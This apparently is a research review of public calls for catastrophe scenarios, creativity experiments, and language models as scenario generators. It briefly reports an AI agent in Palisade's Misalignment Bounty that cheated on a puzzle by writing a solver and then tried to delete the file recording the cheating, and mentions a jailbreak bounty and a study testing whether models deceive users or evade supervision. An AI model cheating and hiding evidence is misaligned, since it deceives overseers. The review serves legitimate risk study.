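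Most of those who replied disagreed. Ingram (2007), in *Freakonomics gives trolling lessons*, described almost 600 comments within a week. In dozens of them, readers asked what the subject had to do with economics, and in others they called such posts reprehensible. The New York Post published an editorial about the exercise. CBS News' *Competitive Research* was more favorable, comparing it to a company studying its rivals. Schneier, who had run a very similar contest on his blog, thought that running one on a mainstream newspaper's website was different.

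The critic Gabriel Schoenfeld made a more specific objection, quoted in Lead and Gold's *Open source training tips for terrorists* (2007). Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda recruit, had struggled at a Minnesota flight school before 9/11. Schoenfeld argued that Moussaoui might have needed only slight prompting, perhaps from a clever scenario on a blog, to find an easier way to attack. This is speculation about one man, but the reader who matters most is someone like him, already committed to violence and short of workable ideas.

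Levitt answered the next day in Freakonomics' *Terrorism, Part II*. He had received more hate mail than at any time in almost a decade, from people who could not decide whether he was "a moron, a traitor, or both". He supposed that terrorists spend their days thinking up plots, and argued that they have an almost infinite number of simple methods available. He took six years without a major attack in the United States as a sign that terrorists were either incompetent or not really trying to cause terror. He thought it more likely that the threat was small than that the government had been very successful.

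This defence undermines Levitt's original case for asking. Simple attacks that are obvious to terrorists are probably obvious to the police too, so a list of them is not much of a public service. Any suggestion that told defenders something new might also tell some attackers something new. His count of readers doesn't settle the matter either, because a defender has to be in a position to act on an idea, whereas one attacker may be enough to cause harm. Neither Levitt nor Schoenfeld pointed to any defender or attacker who had used a reader's suggestion.

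Levitt's remarks about officials were more useful. He argued that a CIA employee gets in trouble after an attack only if no written report had mentioned the possibility. Agencies therefore write so many reports that nobody follows them up. If he was right, hundreds more scenarios from the public would make the problem worse unless someone had time to sort them.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Challenge

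OpenAI announced its challenge together with Preparedness, a new team meant to track and guard against catastrophic risks from the company's most capable models. OpenAI wanted to find "less obvious areas of concern" and to recruit staff. OpenAI (2023) asked entrants to imagine they were malicious and had unrestricted access to four products: Whisper, which transcribes speech; Voice, which turns text into speech; GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images; and DALL·E 3, which makes images. They had to describe "the most unique, while still being probable, potentially catastrophic misuse".

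The entry form limited answers to 20 or 100 words and a document to three pages. It also asked entrants to imagine that they had joined the Preparedness team, which gave OpenAI a sample of how each would work on the problem. Neither Schneier nor Levitt had asked for anything like this. The form also kept entries private, so people had less reason to withhold alarming ideas.

OpenAI received hundreds of entries in about six languages. It graded them on technical rigour, uniqueness, the scale of possible damage and clarity, and said the best ones combined thoughtful ideas with proofs of concept. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy received 135 submissions to a contest it ran the same year for new arguments about when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be (Schukraft, 2023).

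OpenAI announced ten winners but listed only nine, calling them "some" of the top ten, and didn't explain the omission. The tenth entrant may have preferred to stay anonymous, or OpenAI may have thought the title too hazardous to print. The company had promised to publish novel ideas and entries, but its announcement contains only names and entry titles. A few of the titles still reveal both a target and a general means of attack, so in those cases OpenAI published what Bostrom would call the idea but withheld the data. OpenAI also said that the exercise had revealed new types of risk, but didn't say which ones were new or to whom.

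Roughly 70 per cent of entrants emphasised that OpenAI's models could make malicious people more persuasive, for example in radicalising others online, polarising the public or influencing politics. None of the nine published titles mentions any of these. The closest is about finding targets for blackmail and scams, and the others concern subjects such as finance, medical care and private information. If the judges had drawn nine entries at random from a pool in which 70 per cent emphasised persuasion, the chance of getting none of that kind would be

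0.3⁹ ≈ 0.00002,

or about 1 in 50,000. Persuasion may have played some part in entries whose titles don't mention it. But even if three of the nine depended on it, a random draw would produce so few only about 2.5 per cent of the time. The judges evidently preferred less common subjects, as their uniqueness criterion would lead one to expect. OpenAI had to read hundreds of entries, most of them on one theme, to find a small number on others.

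### Why so many entrants chose persuasion

OpenAI's instructions could have caused the clustering in two ways. Their only worked example was about deceiving workers at a vital facility, which is a form of persuasion. The entry form also referred people to a list of risks in the same announcement, which began with "individualized persuasion". Experiments on examples in briefs make it likely that the instructions had some influence. But entrants did not simply copy the example. The themes OpenAI reported were mostly about influencing the public rather than tricking particular employees, which fits the list better than the example.

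The products may matter more, because all four work with speech, text or pictures, which are used for propaganda and impersonation. Seeing how an image generator could help with a biological weapon takes some technical knowledge, but almost anyone can see how it could produce a false political advertisement. A persuasion scenario is also easy to explain in 100 words.

News coverage could have led people to similar ideas. The challenge opened just before the UK's AI Safety Summit, and the United States and India were both due to hold national elections in 2024. If news was the main cause, entries in different languages should have reflected different national concerns. OpenAI did not publish a breakdown by language or explain how it classified entries.

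Another possible explanation is that OpenAI had asked for something "probable", and entrants independently concluded that persuasion was the most probable serious misuse of these products. In that case the 70 per cent would be a rough survey of what the public feared, which has some value but is not the purpose of a search for overlooked risks.

The products and the word "probable" seem to be the best explanation, with a smaller contribution from the order of the risk list. Schneier's contest is a reason to give the worked example less weight, because his entrants also settled on a few broad categories, with only brief examples and no product to work from. OpenAI could easily have tested this by sending out two versions of the form at random, one with the example and one without. With 400 entries split equally, it would have had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 70 to 56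 per cent without the example. Other versions could have changed the products or the order of the list.

### Calls since 2025

Recent public calls about AI have mostly asked for failures that an organiser can reproduce. The closest to the Preparedness Challenge is a contest that Palisade Research, a non-profit, held from 5 August to 9 September 2025. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes how contributors submitted cases of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. Each entry had to include instructions for the agent and a sealed computing environment to run it in. The organisers ran an agent on every entry, used a language model to search the logs for real misbehaviour, and then had people review all the examples.

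The organisers received 295 submissions and gave nine awards of between $250 and $1,000, a total of $3,750. In the winning entry, an agent that had to solve a puzzle by hand wrote a program to solve it, then tried to delete the file that recorded the cheating. The test removed much of the uncertainty about plausibility because the organisers could watch the behaviour happen. It did not show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use, since contributors could keep adjusting an entry until the agent misbehaved.

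The eight judging criteria included novelty, plausibility and "viral potential", meaning that the public should want to share the story. Schneier had also favoured entertaining entries. The organisers told people to avoid well-known cases such as cheating at chess, but three of the nine winning titles name a puzzle or a guessing game, which are similar. Palisade published all the submissions, which was less risky than publishing plans for attacks because most entries showed an AI agent failing at a task it had been given.

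OpenAI's later programmes also start from harms the company has already defined. In the *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025), experienced researchers could apply to find a single prompt that would make the model answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry, with $25,000 for the first to succeed. OpenAI chose the questions, so participants tested a safeguard and didn't have to invent a threat. The *Safety Bug Bounty*, a public programme from 2026, accepts reports of some harmful actions that aren't on its list, but they must show "plausible and material harm". A separate open competition to find flaws in the company's gpt-oss models drew more than 600 submissions, according to ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, so requiring evidence evidently doesn't deter the public.

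The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists bug bounties, scenario planning and threat modelling as separate ways of identifying risks. Developers have tended to open bug bounties to the public and keep scenario planning and threat modelling for specialists. For instance, one company framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) provides for workshops with internal and outside experts to find new catastrophic scenarios. The French defence ministry's RADAR programme also works with a chosen group.

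Calls that still let the public submit purely imagined catastrophes may have an artistic purpose. In 2025 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine about man-made threats to humanity, held a short-story contest judged by the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson. The threats suggested in the call, which the Society of Environmental Journalists circulated as *DEADLINE* (2025), ranged from nuclear weapons to "bioengineered zombies", and utopian stories were allowed as well as disasters. The prizes were $3,000 for the winner and $500 for each of four runners-up, according to Gassman (2025), a writer who reposted the call. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) described the aim as filling civilisation with art when it announced the winners. The top prize was three times Palisade's, although a story didn't need to contain any workable steps to win it.

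## Experiments on how people imagine new threats

The entrants who sent Schneier and OpenAI so many variations on a few themes behaved much like volunteers in psychological experiments on imagination. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have asked people to invent harmless things, such as animals from another planet, and have found that the inventions usually stay close to what the inventors already know. The experiments explain fairly well why this happens, but give weaker evidence about how an organiser could get people to imagine a wider range of things.

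### Why imaginary animals have legs

In 1994 Thomas Ward, a psychologist at Texas A&M University, published experiments in which people imagined and drew animals from another planet. The animals didn't have to resemble those on Earth, but they were consistently symmetrical, with sense organs and limbs. *The inadvertent use of prior knowledge in a generative cognitive task* (Marsh, Ward and Landau, 1999) recounts that people told to go beyond their "wildest imagination" included the same features. Ward found the same structure in creatures by science-fiction writers, so professional experience doesn't remove it. He called the tendency structured imagination, because new ideas take their structure from categories people already have.

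Ward's group later studied where the structure comes from. They asked 71 students to draw an animal from a planet very different from Earth. Of the animals drawn, 99 per cent had at least one ordinary sense organ, 97 per cent had at least one ordinary limb, and 91 per cent were symmetrical. Afterwards, 63 per cent of the students named a particular Earth animal that had influenced them. Their drawings scored 3.2 for originality on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 for the other students' drawings.

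A separate group of 30 students had listed the first 20 animals that came to mind. The more readily an animal came to mind, the more often the inventors had used it, with a correlation of about 0.7 excluding humans. There was no such correlation with how typical an animal seemed. Humans were an exception, since only one of the 30 students listed them but 12 of the 71 inventors used them. The listing and inventing tasks probably brought different animals to mind. If so, the wording of a brief can change which ideas people start from.

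Adding an unusual condition may not stop people from starting with familiar ideas. In another experiment, 135 students designed tools for intelligent aliens, and about half were told that the aliens had no limbs. Of the students told this, 72 per cent still started from an Earth tool and then adapted it, for example by replacing the handle with a mouthpiece. Of the others, 64 per cent started from an Earth tool. A brief with a strange setting may likewise lead contributors to add strange details to a familiar premise.

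Asking for creativity helps a little. When students invented alien fruit, 66 per cent of those given no special instruction relied on a real fruit, compared with 62 per cent of those told to be as creative as possible and 48 per cent of those told to use their wildest imagination and not feel bound by fruit on Earth. Each instruction raised average originality from 2.6 to about 3.1 out of seven. The Pentagon gave this kind of instruction in 2001 when it asked for "off-the-wall ideas".

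### What examples do

Organisers often include an example to make the task clear. Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) tested how examples affect what people invent in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*. In their first experiment, 94 students had 20 minutes to draw as many new creatures as they could. About half first spent 90 seconds looking at three examples, each with four legs, antennae and a tail. On average, each of these features appeared in 24 per cent of the creatures drawn by students who had seen the examples and 11 per cent of those drawn by the others. Students in both groups drew about three creatures each, so the examples didn't increase output.

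A delay made little difference. In the second experiment, with 91 students, an interval of 23 minutes between examples and drawing did not significantly weaken the effect. The third experiment tested a warning, using four groups of 20:

| What students saw and heard | Average share of creatures with each example feature |
|---|---|
| No examples | 16% |
| Examples | 25% |
| Examples, and an instruction to be as different as possible | 33% |
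| Examples, and an instruction to produce similar ideas | 44% |

The difference between 25 and 33 per cent could easily be chance, so the warning may not have backfired, but there is no sign that it helped. The last group's result suggests that the students who only saw examples weren't already trying to copy them.

People copy from examples even when they remember what to avoid. Marsh and colleagues taught volunteers made-up words with regular spelling patterns, then asked them to invent new words that copied nothing from the examples. The new words tended to follow the same patterns, although the volunteers could list the features they were supposed to leave out.

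Examples can also pass on a theme. In a study by Marsh, Bink and Hicks, when the shared features of the examples suggested hostility, participants added hostile features that none of the examples contained. Unscrambling sentences with a mildly hostile theme had a similar effect. A brief about terrorism has a hostile theme, so it may draw contributors away from accidents and neglect. In *How Evaluations of Recent Experience Constrain*, a master's thesis from the University of Georgia, people conformed most to examples they believed came from highly credible sources. If that holds for threats, an example from a security agency will constrain people more than the same example from a stranger.

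But copying doesn't always reduce originality. In another experiment with alien drawings, people who saw examples copied some of their features but included as many rare and novel features as people who saw none. The copied features replaced common ones. Showing an example may therefore make entries more alike without making the best ones worse, which is less of a problem for an organiser who needs only a few good scenarios.

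### Films as ready-made examples

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom suggested that people judge which futures are realistic partly by the films they have seen and the novels they have read, and so overestimate the probability of scenarios that make a good story. He called this good-story bias. His example was a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, without warning and without being replaced. The film would be dull, but that outcome may be much more likely than a war in which human heroes defeat an army of robots. Bostrom advised giving boring scenarios more credence and dramatic ones less.

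Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, described a related problem in 2007, which he called "generalization from fictional evidence". He had noticed that people who brought up *The Terminator* in conversations about AI used it as if it were a historical precedent, even though they did not believe it was a prophecy. He also objected that a storyteller has to choose what happens at every point and cannot write that a character carries a sword with 30 per cent probability. A plot therefore includes many details whose likelihood nobody has assessed. The same is true of scenarios written for defenders.

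Neither writer tested the idea, and Bostrom offered it only as a supposition. The experiments support part of it, since people build on whatever comes to mind first, but they don't show that fiction is the usual source. Only 19 per cent of Ward's 71 inventors mentioned influences such as science-fiction books and films, far fewer than mentioned real animals. People know many real animals but hardly any real catastrophes, so films probably influence imagined disasters more than imagined animals. Recent events also influence imagined disasters, and several of Schneier's entrants described a larger version of a real attack. An organiser could learn more by asking contributors afterwards what had influenced them, as Ward's group did.

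The best-documented case of a film shaping security policy is *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* reports that President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the weekend it came out in 1983. A few days later he described the plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Kaplan (2016), a journalist who has written a history of cyber war, reports that Vessey returned a week later and said "the problem is much worse than you think". Memos and studies followed, leading to NSDD-145, a directive on computer security. Reagan signed it on 17 September 1984, according to an extract from Kaplan's book on the Barnes & Noble website.

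Experts already knew about the kind of attack the film depicted. Lawrence Lasker, one of its writers, told MEL Magazine that Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had advised on it. People inside the National Security Agency (NSA) had also been warning of such attacks for some time, according to *Nervous System*, an article from the consultancy BRG. But the scenario was new to the president, and the film brought it to his attention when he could order a response. A memo from the same experts might not have done so.

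Officials wrote the policy itself, and Kaplan names Donald Latham, a Pentagon official, as the directive's main author. The directive put the NSA in charge of securing the nation's information systems. Critics in Congress objected to giving a spy agency so much authority at home, and a 1987 law limited the NSA's role to military computers.

Much of the story comes from Kaplan, and New America also relies on his book. The directive came 15 months after the question and may have had other causes. One success also can't show how often films are good guides, and nobody is likely to write about a film that alarmed an official over a threat that turned out to be empty.

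### From creatures to catastrophes

A useful scenario has to be workable, unlike a drawing of an imaginary alien, so ideas that would look unoriginal in a drawing often make sense in a scenario. Hospitals do need electricity, for example, and attackers often copy one another. Smith and colleagues say that following earlier experience isn't always undesirable. Fixation does the most harm when defenders already know the familiar ideas, which is normally why they consult outsiders.

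Experiments on engineering design are closer to the task. Smith and colleagues describe an earlier study in which engineering students and professional designers worked on practical objects, including a spill-proof cup and a measuring cup for blind people. The participants copied unsuitable features of the examples they were shown, sometimes even when the instructions explicitly ruled them out. They also copied omissions. When the example measuring cup had no overflow device, their designs tended not to have one either. If a sample scenario leaves out the emergency services, contributors might leave them out too.

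Most of the other participants were students working for about 20 minutes for course credit. People with more time and knowledge might get past their first idea, but the French defence ministry's writers spent more than a year on two stories and still reused technologies from older science fiction. People asked for catastrophe scenarios will probably start with familiar ones and copy any example they are given, though the experiments can't show how strong these tendencies will be.

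### Four remedies applied to one brief

In March 1989 a solar storm cut off Quebec's electricity for about nine hours. Suppose that a regional government wants to know what a much longer power cut would do, and sends out this brief:

> A solar storm has cut off the electricity across our region for three weeks. Hospital generators run out of fuel and looting begins. What else could go wrong? Be as original as you can.

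The two examples are ones that most people would think of anyway, and many answers will probably be variations on them.

**A more abstract prompt.** Ward's group ran three experiments in which some people received instructions to think of specific Earth animals, while others were to think about a planet's environment and what living things need to survive. The second approach produced more novel creatures. Explaining may help as well. In *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation*, people who had to explain their thinking before and during the task gave more imaginative responses. Adding an example that didn't fit the others made no such difference. The brief could therefore become:

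> The electricity has been off across our region for three weeks. List what people need to stay alive and well, and what must keep working for them to get it. Choose one need and explain, step by step, how it could go unmet.

Screeners can also check the step-by-step explanation. If the government wants to exclude ideas it has already heard, it should describe them by category. Ezzat, Agogué and colleagues (2018) found in *Specificity and Abstraction of Examples* that telling people to avoid specific common examples increased fixation, while describing the same examples more abstractly reduced it and doubled the number of creative ideas. "Leave out failures of backup power" should therefore work better than "leave out hospital generators running out of fuel", though it would also exclude any good ideas in that category.

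**Working alone before meeting.** Karan Girotra, Christian Terwiesch and Karl Ulrich (2010) compared groups of four students who worked together throughout with groups whose members first worked alone and then met. The second arrangement produced about three times as many ideas in the same time, and its best ideas were better. People in a group also absorb one another's ideas without noticing. Marsh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people returned a week after a group session and tried to produce ideas that nobody had offered there. About 20 per cent of their "new" ideas were repeats. For this remedy, the government would add:

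> Write your answers alone for 20 minutes and hand them in before discussing them. We will then meet to combine and extend them.

Working alone protects people from one another's ideas but not from the examples in the brief. In an experiment on toy designs, people working alone copied more features of the examples than groups did. The government should therefore also remove the generators and the looting from its brief. For more dangerous subjects, written answers also let the organiser remove a hazardous idea before the others hear it. In Meltzer's session at the Department of Homeland Security, all the participants heard every idea.

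More ideas are useful only if someone picks the right ones. *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection*, by Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, reports that earlier research had linked having more ideas to having more good ones, but had found no relation between the number of ideas and the quality of the ones people selected.

In a **premortem**, an exercise devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, people imagine that a plan has already failed and write down why. Klein's 2007 article in Harvard Business Review says that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. He cites Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), who asked people to explain events and examined how many reasons they gave and of what kind. They did not measure whether the reasons were correct, so the 30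 per cent can at most be an increase in the number of reasons.

Mitchell and colleagues also separated two things that a premortem combines, placing an event in the past and treating its outcome as certain. Certainty produced the richer explanations, while the change of tense did little by itself. A premortem version of the brief should therefore be definite about the failure:

> The power cut is over. Our emergency plan failed, and far more people died than we thought possible. Write down every reason you can think of.

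Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) had people review a university's plan for an influenza epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticising it did. Lower confidence is useful if planners are overconfident, but it doesn't show that the reviewers found more of the plan's real faults. A premortem also needs a plan to criticise, so it is better for finding weaknesses in existing defences than for finding new kinds of disaster.

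**Recruiting outsiders.** Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010) studied 166 scientific problems that companies had opened to outside solvers, in contests involving more than 12,000 scientists. Solvers were more likely to win when their expertise was further from the problem's field. This is evidence for recruiting outsiders, but these outsiders were scientists who chose which problems to attempt, and the companies could test whether a solution worked. Companies also had little reason to post problems that their own specialists could easily solve.

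Poetz and Schreier (2012) compared about 50 ideas from users of baby products with about 50 from a manufacturer's professionals. Company executives who didn't know where each idea came from rated the users' ideas higher for novelty and benefit to customers, but somewhat lower for feasibility. Those users knew the problem from daily life. For scenarios about a power cut, the closest equivalents would be pharmacists, dialysis nurses and water plant operators, who know what their work depends on. Novelists might still help, but this study isn't evidence for that.

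Outsiders can be worse on average and still supply the best idea. Suppose judges score scenarios on a numerical scale. Experts average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, while outsiders average 4 with a standard deviation of 2. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 expert scenarios will score about 7.5 on average and the best of 100 outsider scenarios about 9. With one scenario from each group, the experts would usually do better. Recruiting outsiders therefore makes most sense when an organiser can attract many of them and has screeners who can recognise the best entry. For this remedy, the government would send people in many occupations a page describing its emergency plan and ask:

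> The electricity has been off across our region for three weeks. Which part of your work would fail first, what would fail because of it, and does our plan allow for that?

The government's own planners could answer the same question separately, which would allow the blind comparison missing from the accounts of closed sessions.

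## Tests of language models as sources of scenarios

A language model can write hundreds of catastrophe scenarios in an afternoon, but a defender gains little if most of them are versions of the same few disasters. Researchers have mainly tested models on harmless tasks, such as inventing consumer products. The models' ideas were often good, but more alike than those of a group of people.

### Good ideas that resemble one another

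The most detailed comparison is *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, by Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026). Three of them also ran the 2010 experiment on working alone before meeting. In 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, 50 MBA students proposed products for college students that could sell for $50 or less. The researchers picked 200 of these ideas at random and had the March 2023 version of GPT-4 produce 200 more. GPT-4 produced 100 of its ideas from the students' instructions alone and 100 from those instructions plus six ideas that had done well in earlier classes. College-age Americans then rated how likely they were to buy each product, and a separate panel rated how novel it was. About 20 people in each panel rated each idea.

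| | Students | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with six examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average likelihood of purchase** | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| **Ideas among the best 40** | 5 of 200 | 15 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| **Average novelty rating** | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| **Average similarity between ideas** | 0.221 | 0.414 | 0.428 |

The last row comes from a program that turns each description into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the description's meaning. The program then compares the directions of two embeddings. The result, called cosine similarity, is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated texts.

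GPT-4's writing style explains little of this. When a model rewrote the students' ideas in GPT-4's style, the ideas' purchase ratings rose by less than one percentage point, which could be chance. After a model rephrased all 400 ideas, 80 to 90 per cent of the gap in similarity remained, so GPT-4 was proposing a narrower range of products than the students.

The comparison is between one model and many people, and a single student asked for 200 ideas would probably have repeated themselves too. But an organiser often has to choose between inviting many people and asking one model many times.

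The students' ideas that differed most from anything GPT-4 proposed also tended to be the ones people were least likely to buy. A company loses little by missing unpopular products, but a defender has more to lose by missing unusual scenarios, because a disaster can happen whether or not the idea appeals to anyone, and finding unusual scenarios is the reason for asking.

Terwiesch and colleagues also reanalysed three earlier studies and found that the models' ideas were more alike than people's in all three. The study closest to scenario writing asked for the consequences of an unlikely event. The average similarity was 0.11 among 1,781 answers from 151 American adults and 0.27 among 1,710 answers from GPT-4. The gap was much smaller in a study of unusual uses for everyday objects (0.17 for Dutch students and 0.19 for the older GPT-3), so the size of the gap depends heavily on the task and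 the model.

### Ways to get more variety

The same researchers tried several ways of getting more varied products from GPT-4o, a model from August 2024. They measured diversity as one minus the average similarity.

| Method | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students, without AI | 0.773 |
| GPT-4o with random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts | 0.757 |
| Students identify a problem and GPT-4o finds another solution | 0.739 |
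| GPT-4o with a random practical constraint, such as fitting in an envelope | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o drafts ideas, then revises them to be more varied | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o with a random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt | 0.686 |
| GPT-4o with the ordinary prompt | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o makes each idea bolder, twice | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o in a new session for every idea | 0.452 |

Varied starting points helped if they were relevant to the task. Asking GPT-4o for bolder ideas made its ideas more alike, because it kept adding the same features, particularly scents. More eccentric personas, including Martians, produced ideas less like the students', but the ideas still clustered.

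The result for separate sessions matters most to anyone hoping to use a model as an inexpensive alternative to a crowd. A model can avoid repeating ideas from earlier in the same session because it can see them, but in a new session it probably starts again from its most likely answers. Running the same prompt in 100 sessions is therefore likely to be a poor substitute for asking 100 people.

Personas are a less reliable remedy than the table suggests. One of the reanalysed studies asked GPT-4 for business ideas that reduce waste, with and without random personas. The ideas were more alike with personas in all four comparisons. An organiser should first test personas on a small batch to see whether they help.

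Another option is to use models from several companies. Terwiesch and colleagues took 100 ideas, in equal numbers, from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The mixture scored 0.763, which was not significantly different from the students' 0.773. GPT-4 Turbo alone scored 0.756, so mixing added little to the best model. Mixing mainly protects against choosing a bad model, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored 0.495 because so many of its ideas were desk organisers. o3-mini came out in January 2025, so newer models were not always more varied. All the models compared are now at least a year and a half old, and current ones may do better.

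Prompts can also tell a model to avoid the obvious. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for testing such prompts. It uses 81 short design problems, ranging from an irrigation system to messages for a political campaign. The researchers varied the adjectives in each problem and combined the resulting versions with 25 prompts. Two prompts only asked for solutions, most of the others set out the steps of a creativity method, and four were designed for language models. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 30B.

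The novelty score, from 0 to 1, measured how far an idea was from the closest idea the model had produced with a plain prompt. The two plain prompts averaged about 0.47, and the best prompt designed for models averaged 0.525 without shortening the list of ideas. One version of TRIZ, an engineering method for solving design problems, reached 0.542 but produced only about nine ideas per list, compared with 19 and 24 for the plain prompts. Short instructions to go outside conventional categories did better overall than most of the elaborate methods, which fits what Ezzat and colleagues found in people.

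All five models scored lower for novelty on the eleven problems taken from published creativity research, including Ward's imaginary animals, than on the full set. Carichon and colleagues suggest that the models had seen many solutions to these problems in training. If so, models will probably be least original about disasters that journalists and novelists have already written about at length.

Even with better prompts, models from different companies gave similar answers, many of them about digital technology. Carichon and colleagues connect this with the "artificial hivemind", Jiang and colleagues' 2025 name for the tendency of language models to converge on the same answers to open-ended questions. The IDEAFix tests had no human group, so they cannot show how much more the models converge than people do. A computer did all the scoring, which measured how unusual the ideas were but not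 whether they would work.

Convergence also makes secrecy less useful. If several public models readily produce a scenario, an attacker can probably get it from them too, unless the models refuse the request. Keeping that scenario secret therefore gives less protection than withholding one that only a water engineer thought of.

Models can also help people develop their own ideas. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) asked 486 participants for new uses for car sensors and had car-industry specialists rate the results. The ideas improved both when a model rewrote them and when it asked questions or made suggestions, but only rewriting made them more alike. A second experiment, with 640 people inventing products, supported these findings. An organiser would therefore do better to have a model ask human contributors what happens next in their scenarios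 than to have it rewrite the scenarios.

### Scenarios of harm

Early work on scenarios of harm found the same narrowness. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) asked GPT-4 for stories about how generative AI might damage the news. They compared them with a list of 50 types of harm, grouped into ten themes such as labour, security and well-being, that Kieslich and colleagues had compiled from stories written by people.

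The researchers first gave GPT-4 only the themes and asked for ten stories on each. Its stories covered every listed type of harm in just one theme, trustworthiness. The well-being theme has four types: nine of GPT-4's ten stories involved mental harm, two addiction, two damage to someone's reputation and none physical harm. (A story could involve more than one type.) The people's list came from about 120 usable stories, so GPT-4's 100 stories were a reasonable number of attempts.

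They then named each of the 50 types in turn and asked for three stories about it. Two of them checked whether the stories showed the harm, and found that GPT-4 had succeeded for 39 types. The human list therefore helped a great deal, but GPT-4 still failed on the other 11. When asked for physical harm, it wrote about anxiety and paranoia. It also failed on discrimination, possibly because its safety training steered it away from the subject. For several abstract harms, such as a lack of accountability, it wrote stories about fake news.

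Members of the public rated the original versions of the surviving stories 3.9 out of 5 for plausibility on average. GPT-4 could evidently write a convincing story once someone had told it the subject. But the count covered only types of harm already on the human list, so it excluded any that GPT-4 described and people had missed, which an organiser would most want to know about.

A follow-up, *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026), used the method to compare policies instead of searching for new harms. It started with nine of the GPT-4 stories, three each about political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested countermeasures, and the 31 for political manipulation alone can be combined in more than two billion ways. A search program picked combinations, a language model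 rewrote the stories as if those measures were in force, and o3-mini rated how severe and widespread the remaining harm would be. When the program was set only to maximize the reduction in harm, it picked measures that the researchers had judged unworkable, including four of the 12 in one of its best sets for sensationalism. In both studies, people supplied the range of possibilities and the model wrote large numbers of stories about them.

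None of these studies compared a model with safety engineers, intelligence analysts or others who look for hazards professionally. The regional government with the power-cut brief could do so cheaply by adding a model to its blind comparison of its planners and the outside contributors. Without such a test, the results for consumer products are only a rough guide to how models would do on power cuts. They may do better, because wide technical knowledge helps, or worse, because fewer people have written about how particular local systems depend on one another.

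### A generator that cannot see earlier scenarios

An organiser can also divide the work among several models, so that one writes scenarios and another rejects repeats. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which a team at Amazon built to test whether AI models deceive their users or evade supervision. It produced 1,052 scenarios that put an AI model in a difficult position at work, but the same design could collect scenarios of other kinds.

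1. **People set the range.** The researchers defined seven categories of risk and six kinds of situation, such as a negotiation or a long-term plan. They matched these in 25 pairs and wrote two or three sample scenarios for each pair.
2. **A generator writes one draft.** It receives the definition of the risk, a list of parts the scenario must have and the samples, but none of the scenarios the system has already accepted. Its temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often, is high.
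3. **A critic checks the draft.** It asks, among other things, whether the scenario fits the risk, could really happen and requires a difficult decision. Its temperature is low, so that its standards stay consistent.
4. **The system looks for repeats.** It computes the cosine similarity between the draft and every accepted scenario for the same pair, and rejects the draft if any result is 0.78 or higher. It also labels common plot devices, such as a supervisor asking for something improper, and limits how often each can appear.
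5. **A reviser rewrites rejected drafts.** It sees the critic's comments and the accepted scenarios. If the draft was too similar to one of them, the reviser has to change the setting, the characters and the way the harm comes about. If the draft had some other fault, it keeps the good parts and repairs the rest.
6. **The new version goes back to the critic.** This can happen up to ten times, after which the system accepts the best attempt.

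Kumarage and colleagues hide existing scenarios from the generator to avoid anchoring, in which a model writes minor variations on the scenarios it has seen. People shown examples do much the same. But the generator still sees the sample scenarios and could copy those. The experiment with GPT-4o is also evidence against this approach, since separate sessions that could not see earlier ideas produced the least variety of all. Hiding existing scenarios seems likely to help only if something else varies between drafts. The 25 pairs provide some variation, but the system aims for 50 scenarios per pair, so much of the variety within a pair has to come from the critic and the reviser.

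The similarity check would miss the same story under two different risks because each pair has its own collection. A draft that fails the check ten times can still get in. Similarity scores also depend on which text the program compares. The researchers left out the general description of each scenario because its wording overlapped with the name of the risk. When they included it, the system began rejecting distinct scenarios after accepting only four or five.

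Three language models gave the finished scenarios an average of 2.92 out of 3 for how well they created an opportunity for bad behaviour. Two human experts, who checked 70 scenarios between them, gave an average of 2.34. One of the three models had also written the scenarios, which may have inflated its scores. The experts' score is still fairly good, but an organiser who relied on models alone would have overestimated the collection's quality.

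The regional government could adapt the design to a long power cut by listing the things people need and the occupations that supply them. For each draft, the system would draw one of each at random, such as clean water and a maintenance engineer. The critic would check whether each step in the story follows from the one before. It should treat two stories as repeats if the same failure causes the same harm, even if one is set in a hospital and the other in a prison. People would still have to read the stories that passed.

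### When to stop collecting

The organiser also needs to decide when to stop. A simple estimate uses the number of types of scenario that have turned up exactly once. If the organiser has collected *n* scenarios and *f*₁ types have appeared once, then

chance that the next scenario is of a new type ≈ *f*₁ / *n*.

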